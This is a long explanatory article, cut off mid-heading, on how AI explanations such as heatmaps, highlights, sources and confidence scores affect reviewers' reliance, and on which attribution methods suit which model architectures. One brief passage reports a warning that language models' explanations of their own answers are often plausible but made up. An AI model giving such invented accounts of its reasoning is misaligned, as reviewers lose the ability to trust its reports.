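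Doctors may also ignore the display. Ud Din and colleagues describe only one study as a real-time deployment. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, and the extra detail made their diagnoses worse. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. A provider that surveys doctors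 about a heatmap may therefore get positive answers even if the heatmap doesn't help them catch more errors.

There is hardly any evidence on attention maps. Ud Din and colleagues found only two studies that used them, compared with 20 that used Grad-CAM, and reported no separate result for the maps' effect on accuracy. Since attention maps can put most of their colour on tokens that contribute almost nothing, a provider shouldn't assume that results for other heatmaps apply to them.

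### Highlights save time but hide errors

Colouring words in a text saves reviewers time. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat each question with tags around its key facts, then write a step-by-step answer with matching tags wherever it used one of those facts. Software displayed the tags as colours, so a reader could trace a number in the answer back to the question.

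The researchers asked 63 students to check answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Each student judged ten answers and had at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers recognised as right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
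| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, the students caught little more than half of the wrong answers, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. If the two groups were about the same size and the reported spread is between students, the 17-point loss on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gain on right answers could well be.

Suppose that a lender's system produces 1,000 memos, of which 50 are wrong, and that officers perform like these students. The number of errors they miss is the number of wrong memos times the share they fail to recognise:

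with highlights: 50 × (1 − 0.548) ≈ 23

without highlights: 50 × (1 − 0.722) ≈ 14

The officers would also reject some of the 950 correct memos, about 147 with highlights and 201 without. Their overall accuracy would therefore be higher with highlights (83.0% compared with 78.5%), even though they would miss nine more errors.

Which display gives the higher overall accuracy depends on how often the system is right. Call that share p. Highlights add 5.7 points on right outputs and cost 17.4 points on wrong ones, so they come out ahead when

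5.7 × p > 17.4 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 75%. Nguyen and colleagues similarly estimate that highlights would improve accuracy over whole data sets, because models are usually right. But overall accuracy is the wrong target for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors. In the lender's example, highlights prevent about 54 false alarms but lead the officer to miss nine more errors. They are worth having only if a missed error does less than six times as much harm as a false alarm. Alex may be refused the loan because of a missed error, whereas the officer may just have to look at a file again after a false alarm.

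Asking for highlights also made the models more accurate. On four sets of arithmetic problems, their average error rate fell from about 12.5% to 9.8%, or by about a fifth. That isn't enough to offset the rise in the share of errors that students missed, from 28% to 45%. The models would have to make 38% fewer errors to keep the number of missed errors the same.

The model wrote these highlights as part of its answer. No attribution method measured which words had influenced the output, and a model can highlight a fact and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect accurate feature scores would have. Its result is still a reason to be cautious about such scores, because reviewers usually can't tell how a system chose the words it highlights.

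### Sources help, although many people never open them

Source attribution has better results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with three links to sources, or with both the paragraph and the links. Kim and colleagues call the paragraph an explanation, but it contains reasons to believe the answer, not a description of how the model computed it.

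| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Showing sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points and increased agreement with right ones. No other display was as effective at both. Adding the explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement on wrong answers.

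Agreement with wrong answers is high throughout because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. They also checked that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Many citations in real products would fail such a check, so the benefit would probably be smaller there, and a bad source might even make a wrong answer more convincing.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But people chose whether to open sources, and those who did may be more careful in general, so the links may explain only part of the difference. When the AI was wrong, links also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

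People check evidence much more often when they can open it without leaving the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, an AI system gave a verdict, a certainty score and two documents that opened in the same window. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

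These participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The tasks are too different to compare these results directly with those for links, which look far worse. Choosing "do more research" is easier than committing to the opposite answer, and the participants did not have to carry out the research. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much the documents helped.

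The study compared three groups to measure the effect of adding an explanation. Participants who saw a written justification of the verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for those who saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and 35.5% for those who saw only the verdict and the score. These differences could be due to chance. Participants nevertheless rated the two written explanations as more helpful.

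The table shows the trade-offs in these experiments using the same calculation as for the lender's memos, again assuming 1,000 outputs with 50 errors. Only rows from the same experiment are comparable, because the tasks differ between experiments.

| Experiment and display | Errors missed, out of 50 | Right outputs rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers, no highlights | 14 | 201 |
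| Checking answers, highlights | 23 | 147 |
| Factual questions, answer only | 39 | 312 |
| Factual questions, explanation | 41 | 207 |
| Factual questions, sources | 34 | 253 |
| Factual questions, explanation and sources | 38 | 191 |
| Fact-checking, evidence on the screen | 18 | 252 |

On the factual questions, reviewers made the fewest mistakes overall when they saw both an explanation and sources, but they accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources alone. All of these figures may be optimistic for routine work, because half of the outputs in the experiments were wrong, and an officer who sees one wrong memo in 20 has less reason to stay alert.

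### Labels that announce sources or confidence

A label that shows only that sources exist has very little effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people in the United States a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. The answers came with source icons, one of several indicators of the chatbot's confidence, source icons plus cautious or confident wording, or nothing.

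People rated the accuracy of right answers at an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale, and wrong answers at 3.62. The indicators had only small effects on the ratings, and the effects on trust and overall impression disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Participants gave their impressions but made no decisions, and they saw screenshots, so they could not open the sources. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people check sources, but it suggests that an icon cannot replace a passage they can read.

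Confidence labels affected accuracy ratings as much as the answers' actual correctness did. Answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those labeled low-confidence averaged 3.62. Similarly, the fact-checkers used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty score was high and 46.5% when it was low. Following the score could not have helped them, because the researchers had balanced the verdicts so that those with high scores were no more likely to be right than those with low scores.

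People may also misunderstand what such a score measures. Warren, Eser and their co-authors interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a confidence percentage to mean the probability that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

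### Why people accept wrong outputs

Explanations can increase overreliance, which is the acceptance of wrong AI outputs. According to Kim and colleagues, one of several proposed reasons is that people who lack the time or knowledge to judge an explanation fall back on superficial cues, such as its fluency, and take the explanation as a sign of competence. This fits their finding that explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Several participants said that one-sentence answers felt incomplete or hard to trust, which is a reaction to the answer's form rather than its content.

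People do pay some attention to an explanation's content, however. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half of them there. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

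Another account is based on the time and effort that checking takes. Fok and Weld's maze is a good example, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. If checking takes a lot of either, a busy reviewer may reasonably decide to trust the system. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. The much higher use of documents inside the fact-checking window also fits this account, and so does an interviewed chatbot user's remark that they would probably not check a source when in a rush.

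An explanation may do harm when people use it in place of the evidence, but reading less evidence is not always harmful. Among the fact-checkers, 83% of those without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Yet the groups with explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents and participants could still open a document when something looked odd.

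A lack of feedback may allow bad habits to persist. People in the chatbot experiment at first trusted right answers only slightly more than wrong ones, but the gap became very large after they learned which answers were right. Reviewers seldom get this information. If the officer wrongly confirms Alex's refusal, the lender never finds out that Alex would have repaid, so the officer has no reason to doubt the bar chart next time. This account is plausible but has less direct support, because none of these experiments compared reviewers with and without regular feedback.

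The accounts are compatible, and more than one can apply to the same display. Highlights, for example, make an answer look careful and also shorten the time people spend on it. But the remedies differ. Making checking easier won't help a reviewer who has already taken fluent writing as proof, nor will a plainer display help one who has no time to open the file.

### What reduces overreliance

The best-known remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. The officer would read Alex's file, record "approve" or "refuse", and only then see the score and the chart, so any disagreement with the AI would be obvious. An officer who sees the AI's conclusion first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it.

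*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs of this kind reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A deployer that chooses a display by asking reviewers which they like could therefore reject the most effective one.

The neurosurgeons also read the scans on their own first, and the AI's prediction still raised their accuracy by 5.2 points. Deciding first evidently doesn't stop people from benefiting from good advice. But the study had no group that saw the prediction straight away, so it can't show whether deciding first protected the surgeons from bad advice. The main drawback is that an officer who has to judge every file independently loses much of the time the AI system was meant to save, so a lender may want to reserve the procedure for refusals or large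 loans.

Warren, Shklovski and their co-authors describe a related proposal called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible decision and recommends none. For Alex, it would list the high credit use next to the good payment record and leave the conclusion to the officer. The two medical studies that reported a safety benefit used similar measures. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. These results are encouraging, but two studies are too few to show that either design works in general.

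Showing the evidence on screen is easier to introduce and doesn't slow down reviewers who have no doubts. In the interviews about chatbots, people preferred short excerpts from a source to bare links, because an excerpt shows exactly what the answer relies on. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, so readers see them before the persuasive text. Their results also support leaving out the explanation when the main aim is to catch errors. For Alex's memo, the officer would see each statement with the matching paragraph of the lending policy, and the model's argument for refusal would stay hidden until the officer asked for it.

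Software could also search an answer for contradictions and mark them. The Brazil example shows why this might work, since people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. But the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Nobody in the experiment saw a marked contradiction, and many wrong answers contain no contradiction to mark.

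People follow a confidence score whether or not it is reliable, so it is useful only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones. If memos with a score of 90% are right nine times out of ten, the officer can give more time to the ones with lower scores. If the score is unreliable, the officer will give less attention to some of the memos that contain errors. The display should also state what the percentage refers to.

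Reviewers don't learn from their mistakes, and feedback would address this. A lender could tell officers how the loans they approved turned out and have a second officer re-examine a sample of refusals, since refused applicants leave no repayment record. It could also add some past cases with known answers to the officers' workload. The officers would then find out how many errors they miss, which ratings of their trust in the display don't measure.

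## Which method fits which model architecture?

The architecture limits which explanations a provider can compute, and the reviewer's task determines which are worth showing. In the table, a "run" means passing one input through the model. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about as much compute as one or two runs. TreeSHAP computes SHAP scores quickly for tree-based models.

| Model | Methods that fit | Access needed | Cost per output | Main use for a reviewer |
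|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or additive | Reading each factor's contribution off the formula | The formula | Almost nothing | See what drove the score and what a change would do |
| Boosted trees | TreeSHAP, reruns with changed values | The trees, usually a reference sample | Milliseconds | Spot a wrong or forbidden factor |
| Convolutional image model | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, covering regions | Weights, or only scores for covering | One backward pass to hundreds of runs | Look for shortcuts across many images |
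| Transformer classifier | Relevance propagation, removing sentences | Weights, or only scores for removal | One backward pass, or one run per sentence | Find text to reread |
| Language model with open weights | Gradient methods, ContextCite, AT2 | Weights | A few passes to dozens of runs | Find what influenced a statement |
| Language model behind an interface | Editing or removing passages, matching to sources | Permission to rerun | One new answer per edit, often repeated | Check a statement or test a suspicion |
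| RAG system | Quoted citations, removing passages | The documents, plus the model access above | Little for citations, more for removal | Verify statements |
| Vision-language model | Covering regions, cleaned attention maps | Permission to rerun, or weights | One run per region, or almost nothing | Find the part of the image to inspect |
| State-space or hybrid | Removing passages, specialised gradient methods | Permission to rerun, or weights | A few passes to dozens of runs | Find what influenced a statement |

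### Linear models and boosted trees

In a linear model, each factor contributes its weight times its distance from the reference. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve and adds up the results. The provider can show the officer the whole curve as well as the bar. The curve helps answer questions such as whether Alex should wait another month before applying, because a bar of +12 points could come from a curve that is still rising or one that has started to fall.

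In boosted trees, factors can interact, so a factor's Shapley value depends on which other factors are present. With 20 factors there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the model has 500 trees that each apply five tests, trying every combination against a single reference applicant takes about 2.6 billion tests. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for some models, meaning nobody knows a fast method, but trees are an exception because their outputs add up.

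TreeSHAP uses this by working through the trees one leaf at a time. A leaf five questions deep depends on at most five factors, so the other 15 get no credit for it and at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations matter. Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that is about 400,000 steps.

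The original version fills in missing factors from the training data. Suppose a tree first asks whether credit use is above 80%. Half of the training cases answer no and get 60 points. The others go on to a question about missed payments, where 40% answer yes and get 30 points and the rest get 50. An applicant with high credit use and a missed payment gets 30. Where a factor is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each:

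| Known factors | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 42 = 51 |
| Credit use only | 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42 |
| Missed payment only | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 |
| Both | 30 |

Credit use lowers the score by 9 if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −12. The missed payment gets −9, the average of −6 and −12. Together the two values account for the whole drop from 51 to 30.

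Another version, called interventional, fills the gaps from reference cases that the provider chooses. It takes longer with more reference cases, but it lets the officer see who the chart compares Alex with. Both versions give 0 to a column that no tree uses.

Newer algorithms are faster still. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes one whose running time per tree grows with L × D, though *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* says it suffers from numerical errors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports explaining whole batches of cases in milliseconds on a graphics card. Any of these is fast enough for an officer reviewing one case, so a provider has no reason to use sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP. Some providers also train trees to imitate a more complicated model and then explain the trees. Their charts describe the trees, which may base the same score on different factors than the original model does.

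### Image networks and text classifiers

For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM needs one run and one backward pass. Integrated gradients need 20 to 300 of each. Covering parts of the image one at a time needs no access to the weights, but smaller parts take more runs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 196 runs with squares of 16 by 16 pixels and 50,176 runs with single pixels.

Maps that take little compute are most useful in large numbers. A doctor can learn little from a single bright patch about whether the diagnosis is right, but a provider who looks through thousands of maps may notice that they often highlight a hospital tag. The provider can then cover the tag and rerun the network.

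For a transformer that classifies text, relevance propagation takes about one backward pass. Removing sentences one at a time takes 41 runs for a 40-sentence letter, including one on the original, but it gives a result that a reviewer can understand and repeat, such as "without this sentence, the probability of default falls from 80% to 30%". Attention maps take almost no extra computation, but they are better for suggesting which sentence to remove than for explaining the output.

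### Language models, with and without access

If a language model has open weights, the provider can use nearly every method, and the harder choice is what to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers gradient scores for a single logit, for the model's whole set of next-token probabilities and for its uncertainty. The last two beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models. An officer who wants to know why the model was uncertain when writing the memo needs the uncertainty score, while one asking about "refuse" or "approve" needs the logit score.

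No method is best for everything. Huang and Chan compared methods on Llama and Mistral models by keeping the high-scoring words and measuring how well this preserved the output, and none did best overall. They also note that some perturbation methods take a lot of computation because they need many runs or a second language model to write replacement words.

Removing larger parts of the prompt takes far fewer model runs. If Alex's prompt has 6,000 tokens in 300 sentences and 12 passages, removing one part at a time takes 6,000 runs for tokens, 300 for sentences and 12 for passages. Removing larger parts also leaves text that still reads normally, whereas a sentence with one word missing may distort the model's output. But a passage may contain both the lending rule and its exception, and removing it doesn't separate their effects. A provider can therefore start with passages and then split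 up the few that matter.

These runs take fairly little compute because the model only has to score the answer it has already written. Most closed models don't return the probability of a given text, so the provider has to generate a new answer after each change and compare the wording. Answers can also vary by chance, so each version of the prompt has to be run several times. Five answers for each of the 12 removals and five for the full prompt make 65 answers for one memo. That may be worthwhile for a disputed refusal but not for every application.

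The text-only method of Rezaee and colleagues moves this burden to training. A provider would probably have to repeat the training when the closed model changes. Asking the model to explain its own answer takes fewer resources, but Rezaee and colleagues warn that such explanations are often plausible but made up.

A RAG system adds a search step, and errors in that step need a different display. If the search misses the current lending policy, no attribution method applied to the prompt can give the policy a score, because the model never received it. The officer should be able to see the search terms and which documents the search returned.

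### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Covering one image region at a time works for any of them, and a six-by-six grid takes 36 extra runs. Attention maps are much faster to produce, but their reliability depends on the language model used. Zhang and colleagues examined two models that share an image encoder but have different language models. Attention sinks took 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. A provider that changes the language model should therefore check its attention maps again, even if the image encoder stays the same.

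As a compromise, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* proposes training a small system to predict, from attention, how much each region affects the output, much as AT2 does for text. This lets the user see the map while the model is still writing.

### State-space and hybrid models

A state-space model, such as Mamba, processes text in order and stores information from it in a fixed-size memory. It doesn't refer back to individual words, so it has no ordinary attention map. Hybrid models combine these memory layers with attention layers, and a map of the attention layers alone omits information carried by the memory layers. If a hybrid stored the word "arrears" early in Alex's letter and used it much later, the word could look pale on the map even though it affected the recommendation.

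Removing passages still works, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Gradient-based methods need new rules for the model's memory. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two methods for Mamba models, MambaLRP and LaTIM, and adds one that also covers hybrids. It scores the same answer twice, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen words replaced by end-of-text markers. One backward pass then divides the change in the answer's log probability among those words.

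Ordinary gradients would not add up to that change. If restoring the words raises an attention weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies from 1 to 3, their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. Multiplying the gradients at the end point by the changes in value and weight gives 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. DeltaTrace uses the average weight and value across the two runs, 0.4 and 2, and gets 0.4 × 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. It uses similar rules to trace the change back through every layer, including the steps that write to the memory and read from it.

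Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model. For 96% of 48 questions, the highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every fact needed for the answer, compared with 58% for FlashTrace, an earlier method. But when an answer drew on eight facts hidden in a long text, the top 10% of tokens contained only about 15% of the evidence, so an unmarked sentence may still have influenced the answer. The method takes less than a second per answer on an ordinary transformer of similar size.

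### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent also calls tools, such as a database search, and reads the results. The final answer therefore depends partly on text added after the user's prompt. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, which introduced FlashTrace, explains that older attribution tools tend to attribute the answer to these intermediate steps rather than to the original input.

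Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence along every path. Suppose that 90% of the influence on "refuse" comes from the reasoning step "the customer has missed three payments", and 10% comes directly from Alex's letter. That step gets 80% of its influence from the bank statement and 20% from the letter. Direct attribution gives the letter 10% and the bank statement nothing. Following the paths gives the bank statement 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the letter 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. An officer who opens the bank statement can check whether the payments were really late.

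Walker and Ewetz report that such graphs improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. FlashTrace instead goes back through the reasoning for a limited number of steps. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that FlashTrace runs over 130 times faster than existing methods and that even one step back improves faithfulness. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem in vision-language models, where attribution that should go to the image goes to the model's own reasoning. It argues that a limited number of steps back can still miss the original evidence.

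*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph without the model's weights by removing one piece of the prompt or reasoning at a time and measuring how the probability of every later piece changes. A text with 60 pieces has up to 1,770 pairs but needs only about 60 runs. The method still needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which rules out many closed models. Like other methods that remove one piece at a time, it can miss information that appears twice.

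*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a few sentences in a model's reasoning have an outsized influence on the rest, typically those that set out a plan or backtrack. These are good places for the officer to look for errors in the reasoning. To check the facts, the officer also needs the steps that took figures from the file.

Agents add steps between an input and the output it influences. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that promised a customer a full refund through travel insurance. The promise rested on the customer's health reason and on an insurance entry that the agent had looked up much earlier. Ordinary attribution pointed to the latest tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance, so a reviewer who opened it could neither confirm nor reject the promise.

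Tokengeist applies an attribution method repeatedly. It finds the three earlier turns that matter most to a statement, then repeats this for any of those turns that the model wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it goes to the turn where the agent called the tool and traces where the search terms came from. It stops at the user's messages and the system's instructions.

On customer-service conversations from airlines and shops, this raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. The exact route was less reliable. With the best combination of model and method, the F1 score was 63 out of 100 for the links between turns and lower for the exact words within a turn. A display should therefore let the reviewer open whole turns, and shouldn't highlight a few words as the precise source. Language models also produced the reference answers, although people checked samples of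 them, so the figures measure agreement with a careful annotation and not with the agent's actual computation.

Tokengeist can also trace conversations from closed models by running a small open model on the transcript. The result shows where the needed information appears, but not which turns the closed model used. This is enough to check the refund but not to find out why the agent promised it. Tokengeist expands each turn only once, so a typical conversation of 27 turns needs at most 27 calls to the attribution method. Without this limit, three branches and eight levels would need 3⁸ = 6,561 calls in the worst case.

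A deployer can make all of this easier by keeping a complete record of tool calls and results. Without the insurance entry, the reviewer would have nothing to check, even with a perfect trace.

### Models that explain themselves by design

A provider can choose a model whose computation people can read, instead of explaining a complicated one afterwards. For tabular data, common options are additive models and sparse linear models, which use only a few factors. The bars and curves used to display these models show the computation itself, so reviewers don't need an attribution method that might misrepresent it.

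The drawback is that additive models can't fit some patterns. In the example where the risk score is the larger of two warning signs, an applicant with only the first sign scores 3, one with only the second scores 2, and one with neither scores 0. An additive model that fits these three cases must give 5 to an applicant with both signs, although the correct score is 3. The loss of accuracy depends on how strongly the factors interact in the lender's data. The provider can measure it by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same new applicants.

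Language models are a harder case. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that its developers trained for attribution from the start. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal concepts, within a stated tolerance.
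- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for those changes.

The second condition addresses a weakness of most removal methods, which run the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can process a hidden word as missing information. Its input scores are integrated gradients that start from the hidden version of each word and end at the word itself. Both end points occur in training, but the blends between them never do.

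Steerling also passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, such as "state elections". Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. The known concepts have labels from a library of over 33,000, while the model learned the unknown ones on its own. The developers can strengthen or weaken a concept and observe the effect on the text. Steerling also retrieves similar training documents, but Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't show that a document influenced the output.

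The loss in accuracy is hard to isolate. Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which may explain part of the gap. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five other models averaged about 45%, ranging from 27.9% to 55.4%. The gap was therefore larger for the version that people would use.

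For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer lowers performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of model size. This is encouraging, but the estimates have wide margins of error, and the concept library takes up so much of the smallest models that it distorts their results. The developers also tried removing the remainder, so that every prediction would pass through concepts, but restored it because the model became noticeably less accurate.

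Even when the contributions sum exactly, a reviewer may not understand them. Concepts account for 88% of the size of the contributions, but this figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels for a reviewer to read. A labelled concept can also contain more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that contains hidden information about gender. In lending, a "payment problems" concept could include information about postcodes, and a reviewer would not see this in the display.

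The case for transparent models is strongest when an organisation has to give the true reasons for a decision or look for shortcuts the model has learned, and when a simple model is accurate enough. It is weaker when reviewers mainly need to verify facts, since they can do that with a quoted source for any model. A transparent model can still be wrong, even when its chart is clear.

### Boosted trees for loans

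A lender choosing a model for Alex's application should first compare boosted trees with an additive model. If the two are about equally accurate on new applicants, the additive model is better because its curves show how a change in the application would affect the prediction. Suppose the trees are clearly more accurate.

The officer should see TreeSHAP bars that compare Alex with a fixed sample of recently approved applicants, along with a description of that sample. Columns with nearly the same information should share one bar, because retraining the model can reverse which of them ranks higher. Next to each bar, the officer needs the value the model used and a link to the record it came from. The link can show that a payment record belongs to someone else, which the officer couldn't learn from the bars.

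The display also needs a way to change a value and rerun the model. Suppose the bar for credit use is −17, but lowering Alex's credit use to the average raises the score only from 44 to 52. The officer can tell Alex the result of the rerun, but not the −17. A short list of factors the model doesn't consider, such as a new job, would prompt the officer to look for them in the letter.

The lender should withhold the score and the chart for refusals until the officer has recorded a first opinion, because a refused loan produces no repayment record that could reveal a mistake. The lender should also leave out automatic advice based on the chart's bars. Attention maps aren't an option because tree-based models have no attention mechanism.

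### A convolutional network for chest X-rays

The hospital can produce Grad-CAM maps with very little extra computation, but it shouldn't show them to doctors by default, because heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions and often marked the wrong place.

The doctor should read the X-ray first and then see the prediction, along with how often the network is wrong about this condition in similar patients. For example, a warning that it misses many small lesions gives the doctor a reason to look again even when the prediction is "normal". Earlier X-rays of the same patient should be easy to access, because they are evidence about the patient rather than the network.

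The maps are mainly for the provider, whose staff can search thousands of them for highlights on chest drains, hospital tags and image corners, then test whether the model relies on those features.

If doctors want a map anyway, the hospital could show it only when they click a button, and only for conditions where tests have shown that it usually marks the right place. The label should say that the colours mark patterns that raised the score, not the location of the disease.

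### A legal research assistant on a closed model

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant searches a library of statutes and judgments, then sends the results to a closed model that drafts a memo. The firm can't obtain the model's gradients or attention weights, but it doesn't need them to check most of the memo, because a lawyer mainly needs to know whether each legal statement is correct and still applies.

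The display should put every statement next to the quoted passage, with the court, the date and any later decision that changed the rule, since an accurate quotation can come from an outdated judgment. The lawyer should also be able to open the search terms and the passages that the model retrieved but did not cite. The display should visibly mark statements without a source.

The firm should hide the model's own argument until the lawyer asks for it, because an explanation can undo much of the benefit of showing sources. It should show confidence percentages only if it has checked that they are reliable. It should also leave out word highlighting generated with a substitute model, because the highlighting would look like a record of the closed model's reasoning.

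For the few statements a case depends on, the lawyer can edit a copy of the statute, for example by changing a notice period from 30 days to 40, and regenerate the memo. This takes one new run, or a few to allow for chance. If the memo still gives 30 days, the firm can't rely on the model's memos to reflect the next change in the law.

If the assistant works as an agent over many steps, the firm should save every search and result. An open model can then trace a statement back through this transcript, if confidentiality rules allow a second model to read it. The trace gives the lawyer a list of documents, which the lawyer still has to read to decide whether the statement is right.

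## How can a provider test an explanation before reviewers rely on it?

A provider can do most of the testing without reviewers. It makes sense to start with these tests because they cost little and can rule out a display before anyone organises a trial. They check whether the explanation predicts how the output changes when the input does, whether it stays the same when nothing important changes, and whether it reveals a shortcut that the provider has planted in the model. A display that passes all three may still not help reviewers, so the last test is a trial with them.

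### Changing the input

A provider can test a feature attribution chart on 200 past loan applications. In each one, it sets the factor with the longest bar to its value in the reference case, reruns the model and notes how far the score moves. It then does the same with another factor picked at random. If the factor with the longest bar moves the score further in only about half of the applications, the chart ranks factors no better than chance. In that case, loan officers shouldn't use the chart to find out what drove a score, and the provider could give them a button for rerunning the model instead.

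The test has to match what the attribution scores mean. Removing one factor can change the model's output by a different amount from that factor's bar in a SHAP chart even when the chart is correct, because the bar is an average over many combinations of factors. The provider should therefore average the effect of each change in the same way before rejecting the chart. Edits that produce unrealistic applicants can also cause a mismatch.

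The same test works on sentences in a prompt, even if the provider can't see inside the model. It is particularly important for Rezaee and colleagues' text-only method, which is observational. To test citations, the provider can edit figures in the cited passages. If the answers often stay the same, officers should use the citations only to verify the memo.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

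Researchers often test highlighted text with two measures. Let x be the whole letter, r the highlighted part, and p the probability that the model gives to its original output:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the output depends on the highlighted text, and low sufficiency, because that text is enough to reproduce the output. Suppose the model recommends refusing Alex with a probability of 0.90, and Alex's letter mentions arrears in two sentences:

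| Highlighted text | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences about arrears | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Only one of them | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Two random sentences | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Highlighting only one of the two sentences about arrears scores no better on comprehensiveness than highlighting random text, because the other sentence still mentions the arrears, but it does score better on sufficiency. The random row also matters because deleting any two sentences may change the output a little.

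Both measures can rank methods unfairly. A method that highlights half of the letter will usually score better than one that highlights two sentences, because deleting half the letter changes the output more and keeping half preserves the output better.

### Keeping the same amount of text

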